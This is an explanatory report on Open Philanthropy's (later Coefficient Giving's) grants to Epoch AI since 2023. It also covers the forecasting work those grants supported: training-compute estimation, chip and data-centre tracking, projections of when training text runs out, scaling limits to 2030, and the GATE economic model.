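# Open Philanthropy's grants to Epoch AI since 2023 and the forecasting work they supported

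## What did Open Philanthropy give Epoch AI from 2023 on, and on what terms?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on AI models, chips and data centres and uses it to forecast how AI will develop. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been its main donor since 2022. Between the start of 2023 and October 2026, Epoch recorded eight grants from Open Philanthropy, totalling $45.9 million. Nearly all of the money was general support, meaning it was for Epoch's work as a whole rather than a named project.

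### The two organisations

Seven people, including its director, Jaime Sevilla, founded Epoch in April 2022. Their launch post, *Announcing Epoch*, described their work as gathering data on two decades of machine learning and building quantitative models of when and how fast advanced AI would arrive. They were most interested in "transformative" AI, meaning systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They expected grantmakers, policymakers and researchers to use their findings. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, itself a grantmaker, advised the new group.

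Epoch had no legal entity of its own at first. Its fiscal sponsor, the established research charity Rethink Priorities, received and administered its money and helped run its operations. The first large sum came in June 2022, when Open Philanthropy recommended $1,960,000, according to its *Epoch — General Support (2022)*. Epoch left its sponsor in early 2025 and has since been an independent charity with its own board.

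Strictly speaking, Open Philanthropy recommended grants to Epoch rather than paying for them itself. Its staff looked for promising organisations, investigated them and advised a funder to pay. The funder was usually Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures had no full-time staff and relied on outside advice; in 2023 it paid for $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* also lists a public charity of its own and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which donors direct gifts) as sources of funding, so a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended did not necessarily come from Good Ventures.

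The name change was related to this arrangement. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* describes the organisation as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history, and the organisation acknowledged there that many outsiders thought the two were the same. By then it wanted more donors as clients. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced the new name on 18 November and said it had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than double that so far in 2025. Its mission did not change. One grantmaker therefore made all of Epoch's grants discussed here, as Open Philanthropy up to April 2025 and as Coefficient Giving in 2026.

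### The grants, and one with two dates

Epoch AI's *Funders* page, which lists donations of $70,000 or more, is the fullest record of the grants. The table uses the page's dates and amounts. The purpose of the February 2023 grant and the only known grant duration come from Open Philanthropy.

| Date on Epoch's list | Amount | Stated purpose | Stated length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI | None |
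| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support | None |
| April 2024 (February 2025 according to Good Ventures) | $4,132,488 | General support | Two years |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | FrontierMath benchmark improvements | None |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support | None |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data center tracker | None |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Compute budget | None |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support | None |
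| **Total** | **$45,885,707** | | |

The last grant is just under half of the total. With the June 2022 grant, the total would be $47.8 million, not counting any gifts below Epoch's threshold.

Four of the eight grants have a named purpose, and together they come to $3.6 million, about 8 per cent of the total. "Worldview investigations" was Open Philanthropy's phrase for research into the broad questions on which its choice of grants depends, such as when advanced AI will arrive. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned Epoch to build to test AI models. The data center tracker uses satellite images and permits to follow the construction of large AI sites. Epoch does not explain the "compute budget", but the money presumably buys computing time.

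The other four grants, which total $42.3 million, count as general support. For two of them, those of April 2025 and October 2026, the only evidence for this classification is Epoch's page. That evidence is a little weak, because Epoch lists all of this funder's grants under the heading "General Support", even those with a named purpose. These two count as general support because Epoch gives them no narrower label.

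Sources give different dates for the $4,132,488 grant. Epoch dates it to April 2024, but Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives an award date of February 2025 and a length of two years. Open Philanthropy's own entry also has 2025 in its title and is listed next to other grants from February of that year. This is almost certainly one grant, because the amounts match to the dollar and Good Ventures describes it as following the April 2023 support, which rules out a separate grant in between.

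Epoch may have mistyped the date, but if so, it made the error early. An earlier version of its funding page, *Our Funding*, already dates the grant to April 2024. That version includes gifts from January 2025 but not the $8.5 million from April 2025, so it was probably written in the first months of 2025. If Good Ventures really made the award in February 2025, Epoch was ten months off in dating a grant it had only just received.

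The earlier date also fits Epoch's yearly totals better. Epoch reported raising $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, but the $8.5 million grant and the disputed $4.1 million grant add up to $12.6 million. For 2024 it reported raising $7 million, and apart from the disputed grant its present list shows only one donation that year, of $80,000. Without the disputed grant, nearly all of the 2024 money would have had to come from paid contracts and small donors. This evidence is not conclusive, because Epoch does not explain how it counts grants that run over several years. If it counts each instalment as it arrives, the totals could fit either date.

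Open Philanthropy said its staff first approve a grant conditionally and notify the recipient, then formally recommend it to whoever will pay once the paperwork is done. Epoch may have recorded the date of the first step and Good Ventures the date of the last. But the paperwork normally takes a week or a few weeks, so something else would have to explain a ten-month delay, possibly Epoch's move out of Rethink Priorities. The new company existed in 2024 but was barely in use. Its tax filing for that year, reproduced in Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, shows revenue of $180,010 and spending of $84,231, so the $4.1 million clearly did not arrive there in 2024. The public documents don't show whether the money went to Rethink Priorities that year, with the funder's databases recording it later, or the payer waited until the new charity could take it.

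The date affects what the grant could have paid for. Two years from April 2024 would cover most of Epoch's work that year, including its study of whether AI training can keep growing until 2030. A February 2025 start would exclude that work. It would also mean that the April 2023 grant had to last Epoch almost two years, and that two grants worth $12.6 million then followed within about two months.

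### Reasons and terms

Open Philanthropy explained the $6.9 million grant of April 2023 in two sentences, writing that Epoch studies trends in machine learning to understand the pace of AI progress and help forecast advanced AI and its economic effects, and that the grant follows its June 2022 support and falls within its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. It reused this text for the $4.1 million grant, changing the dates and adding the two-year term. For the "worldview investigations" grant, it left out even the description of Epoch.

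These descriptions cover what Epoch does and which budget the grant sits in, but not how Open Philanthropy arrived at $6,922,565, what it thought of the work it had already paid for, what it expected in return, or whether renewal depended on anything. Open Philanthropy also did not explain why better forecasts would reduce the risks that give the focus area its name, or mention that one of its own staff had advised Epoch. It may well have recorded all of this internally. Its public entries were usually short, so the brevity here is no sign of a careless decision, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the decision against its stated aims.

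Even less is public about the $8.5 million from April 2025 and the three grants from 2026. Epoch's list seems to be the only public record of them, so three quarters of the money since 2023 has no published explanation from the funder. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* gives some possible reasons. Entries usually appear within a few months, some cover several grants, staff sometimes wait for the recipient to announce a grant first, and in rare cases they keep one private to protect the recipient. The usual delay is enough to explain the missing entry for the October 2026 grant, which is only weeks old. It explains the April 2025 money much less well, and protecting the recipient is an odd reason to withhold a sum that Epoch lists on its own website.

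Good Ventures did publish other AI grants from April 2025, including *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, which gave a think tank $11,510,081 over two years. A different donor may have paid for Epoch's grant, leaving Good Ventures with nothing to publish, but this is a guess.

Epoch can spend general support on salaries, rent, software or a project that nobody had thought of when the grant was made, and it can change its plans partway through without the donor's consent. This freedom is very useful to a group that follows a fast-moving field. Sevilla wrote in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the organisation changes its focus fairly often. Epoch can also save money, and it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that they will gain value in the same futures where its work matters most.

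This freedom makes it impossible to trace grant money to a particular paper. If an analyst spends Monday updating the public database of AI models and Tuesday on a report for a paying client, the salary for both days comes from an account that holds the grant, the client's fee and gifts from several other donors, so Monday's work can't be attributed to any one of them. Sevilla described the data work as funded by revenue and philanthropy together, and said that profits from contracts mainly subsidise the public research. The one tax filing from the new charity puts all research spending for 2024 on a single line.

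The effect of a grant is hard to trace even when the grant has a stated purpose. If Epoch would have bought $600,000 of computing anyway, then the grant for its compute budget frees $600,000 of other money, and the grant's real effect is whatever Epoch does with that money. The stated purpose shows what the funder agreed to pay for, but working out what Epoch would not have done without the grant requires evidence about its plans.

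### The grants beside Epoch's budget

In a published funding appeal that counted only the 2022 grant as income so far, Epoch said it had 13 people, equal to nine full-time posts. It sought $6.07 million for the two years from October 2023, with about $2.64 million for the first year and $3.42 million for the second. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy granted it $6.92 million, about $850,000 more than the whole request. This suggests that Open Philanthropy meant to cover the two-year budget by itself, though it never stated the grant's length.

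Epoch then outgrew the budget. It spent $3 million and hired ten people in 2024, according to its *2024 Impact Report*. In the same report, it asked for up to $10 million over the next two years and planned to have 27 full-time staff by the end of 2025 if the fundraising went well. The $8.5 million grant followed within months, but Epoch fell short of its staffing plan, reporting 21 full-time employees and $5 million in spending for 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026). One reason may be that co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and three other employees had left by June 2025 to start Mechanize, a company that makes data for automating work.

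Over those two years Epoch reported raising $17.3 million and spending $8 million. Such a gap is normal when multi-year grants arrive as lump sums, but it shows that Epoch did not need each new grant to cover its immediate costs. In January 2026 it asked for another $3 million for a more ambitious version of its plans, and said it could make good use of a further $10 million. Coefficient Giving's three grants of 2026 total $26.1 million, about twice that combined $13 million.

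The October grant alone is about 4.5 times what Epoch spent in 2025. Neither side appears to have published how long the grant runs. At the 2025 rate of spending, it would last until the spring of 2031. If it runs for two years, as the $4.1 million grant does, it provides about $11.4 million a year, and Epoch would have to more than double in size to spend it all.

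## What did the money support in data on compute, chips and the limits to scaling?

Clients paid for some of Epoch's best-known work. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, including a harder set of 50 research-level problems that Epoch delivered in 2025. That year, Google DeepMind commissioned the report *AI in 2030* and the "Rosetta Stone" paper, on how to compare AI models evaluated on different tests. EPRI, an energy nonprofit, paid for a report on the power demand of AI training. Epoch AI counted 13 commissioned projects and consultations for 2025.

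Client work and donor-funded work sometimes overlap. The Rosetta Stone project helped Epoch launch the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2025. The index combines a model's scores on at least four tests into one number. Google DeepMind helped pay for the method through that project, while general funds presumably paid for the index itself. Conversely, Open Philanthropy paid for improvements to FrontierMath, a client's benchmark.

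Epoch's annual reports list no client for its databases of models, chips and data centers, its study of how much human text is left for training, or its 2024 study of whether training can keep growing until 2030. Epoch probably paid for this work from its general funds, and Open Philanthropy was the largest known source of those.

### Three ways to estimate training compute

AI companies rarely publish how many operations they used to train a model. Sometimes they do publish the size of the model and of its training text, and those two numbers are enough for an estimate. For an ordinary language model the formula is:

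training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, Epoch counts only the active ones.

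The second method multiplies the number of chips, the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they actually reach. Utilisation is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies this method to ImageGPT, an image model that took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Each V100 can do 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At an assumed utilisation of 30 per cent, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch prefers the first method where it has the details, because the second usually requires guessing the utilisation.

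For many leading models Epoch has neither set of details, so it infers their compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then reads off how much compute a given score would have needed. Epoch tested this method by hiding the compute of known models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the largest Llama 3 model, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the estimate was more than four times too high.

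The database's labels show some of this uncertainty. "Confident" means that Epoch puts a 90 per cent chance on the true figure being within a factor of 3 of its estimate. The factor is 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". For a speculative entry of 10^26, the 90 per cent range runs from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, which is wide enough to cover several years of growth in the field.

Estimates based on test scores also tend to overstate the size of newer models' training runs. They rely on a curve fitted to older models, which needed more operations to get the same score because their algorithms were less efficient. Epoch knew this and restricted the comparison to fairly efficient models. For the same reason, it gave no score-based figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It did not use the method at all for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

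### Chips, clusters and building sites

The model database now has more than 3,700 entries going back to 1950. Seven other databases cover hardware. One lists the speeds and prices of over 170 AI chips and supplies the peak speeds for the second method. Another lists over 500 GPU clusters, large groups of chips working as one machine. Epoch compiled it from public reports for 2019 to 2025, and its accompanying paper, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), describes clusters of more than 100,000 chips that use as much power as a medium-sized city.

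Epoch's chip sales database, launched in January 2026, estimates how many AI chips each manufacturer ships, and Epoch converts the totals into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. According to its November 2026 figures, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Some suppliers are growing much faster. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before. Three related Epoch databases estimate who owns the chips, how much computing power five leading AI developers use, and how much memory and other components the chip designers use.

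Operations per second measure only part of a chip's usefulness. Running a finished model also depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, so Epoch built a separate measure of capacity for running models in 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity.

For the data center database, Epoch's analysts look for cooling equipment in satellite images of a site, because nearly all the power that chips draw turns into heat and the cooling has to match it. They estimate the site's power from its cooling, then the number of chips from the power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* was updated on 23 November 2026. Since a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, foundations visible now give some idea of the computing power available in late 2028.

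Epoch identified SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest known site, with a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In the same month, it estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of that capacity.

The Horinger report may have resulted directly from a grant. In January 2026, Epoch wrote that larger donations would let it extend its satellite tracking to China. Coefficient Giving made a grant for the tracker in March, and the report followed in November. The database dates from 2025, so the grant can only have expanded it.

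### How much text is left

More computing power is of limited use for training on text if there is no more text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that developers would use up high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

In their 2024 revision, they estimated how many web pages Google indexes and multiplied that by the average amount of text on a page, which gave about 500 trillion tokens. They lowered this figure to allow for low-quality text, then raised it because developers can train on the same text several times before it stops helping. This gave about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They projected the size of training sets in two ways, from past growth and from the amount of text that future computing budgets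 would call for. Training sets would match the stock of usable text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. This would happen sooner if developers trained smaller models on extra text, which many do because small models are cheaper to run.

The projected date for running out of good text moved several years later, mostly because of two findings by other researchers. Carefully filtered web pages proved as good for training as books and papers, which raised the estimated stock of good text about fivefold. Training on the same text repeatedly did little harm at first, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. The first forecast was therefore wrong about what counts as usable text, and a similar discovery could change the second.

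Two such changes are already under way. Developers now train models on synthetic data, which is text written by AI models. They also train models to reason by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding successful attempts, which requires little new human text. Epoch AI estimated that this reasoning training used less than a tenth as much compute for OpenAI's o1 as the original training of GPT-4o had. But the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while the compute used for ordinary training grew four- or fivefold a year.

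Epoch does not seem to have worked out a new date from this. In January 2026 it listed a study of training data, including synthetic data and reasoning problems, among the projects it could start once it found a funder. The forecast of 2026 to 2032 is still useful for estimating when training sets could match the stock of public human text, but less useful for predicting when AI progress would slow down.

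### Four limits and a factor of 10,000

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch, compared the text supply with three other possible limits to scaling and estimated the largest training run each would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Projection for 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
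| Power, many US sites linked together | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, including images, sound and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Minimum time for each training step | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the least familiar of these. A model processes its training data in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one. Every batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, which takes a minimum time however many chips are available. Developers can use more chips by making the batches bigger, but beyond a certain size the extra examples improve the model very little. A run that has to finish within a few months therefore has a maximum size, though it is so large that it hardly matters before 2030.

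Power and chips are the tightest limits. Considering all the limits together, Sevilla and colleagues concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, an increase Epoch AI compared to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. At fourfold growth a year, this would take about 6.6 years, or until late 2029 counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

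Construction since then mostly supports these projections. The largest site of 2026 could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in a single 100-day run at 40 per cent utilisation. That is one fortieth of the 2030 figure, so the largest site's computing capacity would have to grow about 2.5 times a year to reach it by the end of 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and chips do about 40 per cent more computation per unit of energy each year. If both trends hold, computing capacity at the largest site will grow about 3.2 times a year, enough to reach the 2030 figure by early that year.

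Chip supply is more worrying because the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, twice as fast as the computing power of the chips sold. A developer can keep that up for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the leading developers together probably still used less than half of the world's AI computing power, but that their share might grow much larger within a few years. After that, their growth would depend on how fast factories can make chips.

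Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) added up the power that all its projected training runs would need in 2030. The total was unreasonably high even in the middle scenario, so Epoch lowered its assumptions about investment. The 2024 study had estimated only how large a single run could get, and powering one run is easier than powering all of them. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch, was more optimistic and found that developers could probably overcome every bottleneck it examined. Google DeepMind builds such models itself, but Epoch had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier without a named client.

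None of this shows that anyone will carry out such a run. The largest training run in Epoch AI's public summary for 2026 was still xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 would take another 400-fold increase, or growth of about 4.5 times a year from now on. There may be larger undisclosed runs.

### Anthropic's correction

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, discussed which measurements AI companies could use to decide when to slow down. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and his co-founder Sam McCandlish also disclosed that outsiders had often overestimated the compute used to train Claude, the company's family of models. They said most Claude models released in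 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less.

It is unclear whether Epoch was one of those outsiders. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes five Claude models, all from 2024 and 2025. Four of the estimates are between 1.6 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. Only the fifth, for Claude Opus 4 (2025), is above 10^26, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch labelled that estimate speculative and wrote that the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The statement about 2026 models doesn't cover any of the five, and even a true figure just under 10^26 for Opus 4 would be well within Epoch's range.

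One of the five estimates does agree with what Anthropic has said. In an early 2025 message that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch's figure is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But Epoch derived it from Anthropic's comments about the cost, so the agreement is little evidence of how well Epoch can estimate without the company's help.

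Overestimates by others are easier to find. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own estimates of training runs, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he halved his estimate of the chips involved after the disclosure. He also pointed out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. The same discussion cites McCandlish's clarification that the totals include the later stages of training, so Anthropic did not stay below that threshold by leaving out reasoning training.

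Epoch does not appear to have replied by 5 December, the day after the post. On that date, the newest item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* was a 3 December study of whether people can recognise AI-generated images.

Anthropic's figures are evidence against one of Epoch's forecasts. In May 2025 Epoch projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from about 10 to 80. The 10^26 level matters for policy because laws in California and New York use it as a threshold. One company's models can't establish the total for the whole industry, but if a leading developer mostly stays below 10^26 FLOP, Epoch's lowest scenario looks more likely than it did.

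They also reduce the concern that training text will run out. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs around 18 trillion tokens, or 6 per cent of the stock of text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated.

A company can spend heavily on computing even if its training runs are small. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimated for Epoch that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, less than 2 per cent of the quarter's spending. The rest goes on serving customers, experiments, synthetic data and other training. Epoch's data on chips and data centers are therefore still relevant to Anthropic,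 but they are a poor guide to the size of any one run.

Kaplan compared finished models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127, although the two had predicted text almost equally well before reasoning training.

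## How does the GATE economic model work, and what does it show?

Epoch collects data on the chips and training runs that go into AI. In March 2025 it also published a model of how AI might automate work and contribute to economic growth. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) calls it the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. "Endogenous" means that the model's equations determine how much the world invests in AI and how fast the technology improves.

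In its report on 2024, Epoch AI said it hoped governments and academics would adopt GATE as a standard tool, much as they use DICE in climate policy. DICE, by the economist William Nordhaus, combines models of economic growth and the climate. In it, production causes emissions, and the resulting warming reduces production. GATE links growth and AI development in a similar feedback loop, but one that speeds growth up.

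The paper acknowledges comments from economists and AI researchers but names no funder, and Epoch lists no client for the work, so Epoch's general funds probably paid for it too.

### How money becomes automation

In GATE, the world divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, and AI. The AI money buys chips, research into better chips and research into better algorithms. All three raise effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms:

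C = Q × S

C is effective compute, and Q is the number of operations that the world's AI chips can do in a year. S is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025 and doubles when better algorithms halve the operations needed for the same result. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better chip designs improve only newly bought chips. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch, knew of no earlier model that made this distinction.

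The stock of chips changes as follows:

yearly change in Q = H × I − 0.3 × Q

H is the computing power that a dollar buys, I is investment in chips after subtracting the cost of bottlenecks, and 0.3 is the share of the stock that fails each year. Chip factories take about two years to build, so the model makes fast expansion expensive. At the default settings, adding half the existing stock in one year costs 3.75 times the normal price, and adding as much as already exists costs ten times.

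Research improves chips at a rate that depends on spending and on past progress:

growth rate of H = θ × R^λ × H^(−φ)

R is yearly spending on chip research. The exponent λ sets how much extra spending helps, φ sets how much harder progress becomes as chips improve, and θ makes the formula match the 2025 growth rate. The default λ is 0.14, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only 10 per cent. Software progress follows an equation of the same form. A further term slows progress to zero as chips and software approach their assumed limits. The limit for software is 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency.

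Effective compute then goes either to training models or to running them. More training lets AI do more kinds of work. GATE ranks all economically useful tasks from easiest to hardest, and the share that AI can do is:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log X − log X₀) / (log X₁ − log X₀)

X is the effective compute used to train the largest model, multiplied by about 300 by default to account for letting the model work longer on each problem. The share of tasks stays at 10 per cent until X reaches X₀, where automation starts to spread, and rises to 100 per cent at X₁, where AI can do everything. By default, X₀ is about 10^30.6 FLOP and X₁ is about 10^36.5 FLOP, so each tenfold increase in X between them adds about 15 percentage points to the share.

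The compute left for running models determines the number of "digital workers". Matching one human worker for a year takes 10^15 operations on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The 10^28 operations a year available at the start would supply ten trillion digital workers for the easiest task but only 10,000 for the hardest, even if AI could already do it.

Human and digital workers then produce output together with capital:

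Y = A × E^0.65 × K^0.35

Y is world output, A is general productivity (a constant), E is effective labour (human and digital workers combined), and K is ordinary capital. Users can add a fixed resource such as land, but its default weight is zero. Higher output leaves more money to invest in AI, and the loop repeats. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who reviewed the paper, thought GATE handled this reinvestment better than earlier models such as Tom Davidson's, which also based its forecasts on compute.

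### A planner who knows the future

One imaginary decision-maker, a "social planner" in economists' language, makes every choice about investment and compute. The planner tries to make this sum, taken over all future years t, as large as possible:

sum of e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person and g is population growth, 0.25 per cent a year. The discount rate β is 5 per cent, so later consumption counts for less. The exponent η is 1.45, so an extra dollar counts for less as people get richer. A computer searches for the best plan by starting with a guess and improving it step by step.

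By default, the planner has perfect foresight. It knows from the first year how much compute each task will need and that AI will eventually do all of them. Optional settings weaken the default assumptions. One makes the planner uncertain about how many tasks AI can ever do. Another, the "R&D wedge", makes research seem less rewarding, to reflect that real companies capture only part of its benefits. A third stops people from changing jobs when AI takes over their task.

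### Why the remaining tasks matter

Tasks in GATE depend on each other, so the ones that AI can't do limit the value of the ones it can. Suppose that output requires two equally important tasks, with inputs x and y, and that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. This number measures how easily more of one task makes up for a lack of the other, and below 1 it does so badly. The formula is then:

output = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/y)

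With one unit of each input, output is 1. Raising both inputs to 10 raises output to 10, but raising only x to 10 raises output to just 1.8, and no increase in x alone can take it past 2. Economists call this kind of bottleneck a Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

GATE applies the same idea to a continuous range of tasks:

E = (average of n^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

The number of human and digital workers on a task is n, and ρ is −0.65 by default, which gives an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61. If unlimited digital workers do half of all tasks and no humans change jobs, effective labour can be at most 2.9 times that of an all-human workforce. If all the humans move to the remaining tasks, as the model assumes by default, the limit is 5.8 times. It rises to about 345 times when AI does 90 per cent of tasks, and there is no limit when AI does all of them. Growth in the model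 therefore tends to accelerate as automation spreads.

### Results and the settings behind them

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement published with the paper, gave growth rates during automation of 2 to 20 times the usual 3 per cent a year. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, at the default settings, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks. It passes 30 per cent, a common definition of "explosive" growth, when AI can do 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely.

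The planner starts by spending 24 per cent of world output on AI, or about $25 trillion in 2025. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and AI could eventually do all of their work, so automating it even a few years sooner justifies a huge investment.

With all three optional settings on, growth is 12 per cent when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, and it becomes explosive only around full automation. The R&D wedge alone barely changes the initial investment, but adding a 50 per cent chance that AI can never do more than 30 per cent of tasks lowers that investment to about 15 per cent of output. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) states that the economy could reinvest over a fifth of yearly output in AI even with uncertainty about how much AI can automate, which fits badly with the 15 per cent figure. The two figures may refer to different years or levels of uncertainty, but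 the report doesn't give the settings behind its figure.

In the model's documentation, Epoch AI wrote that four settings seem to matter most: the compute needed for full automation, the point at which automation starts to spread, the returns to chip research, and the returns to software research. It planned a full sensitivity analysis but does not appear to have published one.

The formula for f gives a rough idea of the first two. In its scaling study, Epoch estimated that the largest feasible training run in 2030 would use 2 × 10^29 FLOP. If software efficiency doubles every 16 months from 2025, which is GATE's starting rate, that run would be equivalent to about 4.5 × 10^30 FLOP at the end of 2030, or 1.4 × 10^33 with the allowance for longer running. The table shows the share of tasks AI could then do, changing one setting at a time within Epoch's suggested ranges. Users set the point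 where automation starts as a fraction of the distance, measured in powers of ten, between the compute used in the largest run of early 2025 and the compute needed for full automation.

| Setting | Share of tasks AI could do |
|---|---|
| All defaults | 49% |
| Full automation at 10^33 FLOP | 100% |
| Full automation at 10^41 FLOP | 16% |
| Automation spreads over the last 40% of the distance (default 55%) | 30% |
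| Automation spreads over the last 80% of the distance | 65% |

These results show how much the date of automation depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. They are not GATE's own forecasts, since the model's planner would choose a different training run.

### The gap between the planner and real investors

Actual investment is growing fast but is far below the planner's. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total of up to $740 billion is 3.7 times the yearly spending on computing at the start of GATE, but only 0.7 per cent of the model's initial world output of $110 trillion. The planner's $25 trillion is 34 times the companies' total. That total includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out other investors, but correcting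 for this would leave most of the gap.

Potlogea and Ho offered several explanations. Companies may capture little of AI's benefit, expect regulation and heavy taxes, doubt that robots will be cheap, or follow convention. They could not say which explanation mattered most, and accepted that investors might see something the model leaves out. They still took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The evidence is weak because the model's default investment plan assumes that AI will eventually do all human work, which real investors are unsure about.

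Golub gave another reason to doubt the claim of underinvestment. AI research can also cause harm, such as political instability or the loss of control over weapons, and the companies doing it don't bear all of the harm themselves, so slower development might be better for society. Potlogea and Ho agreed that such harms count against their conclusion.

GATE's assumed cost of expanding the chip supply also fits recent data poorly. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth in computing capacity that Epoch estimated, the model's default formula makes chips more than ten times as expensive as normal, but real prices have not risen nearly that much. The model thus seems to overestimate both the cost of rapid expansion, which delays automation, and investors' willingness to pay for it, which brings automation forward.

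### Other objections

The figure of 10^36.5 FLOP for full automation comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which based its estimates on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Epoch's range for this figure, 10^33 to 10^41, spans a factor of 100 million. Erdil and colleagues acknowledged that a single measure of effective compute can't separate algorithms that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities from those that create new ones. They also left out the supply of training data, so the forecasts may be too early. But the modest size of Anthropic's 2026 training runs suggests that software may be improving faster than GATE's default of 70 per cent a year.

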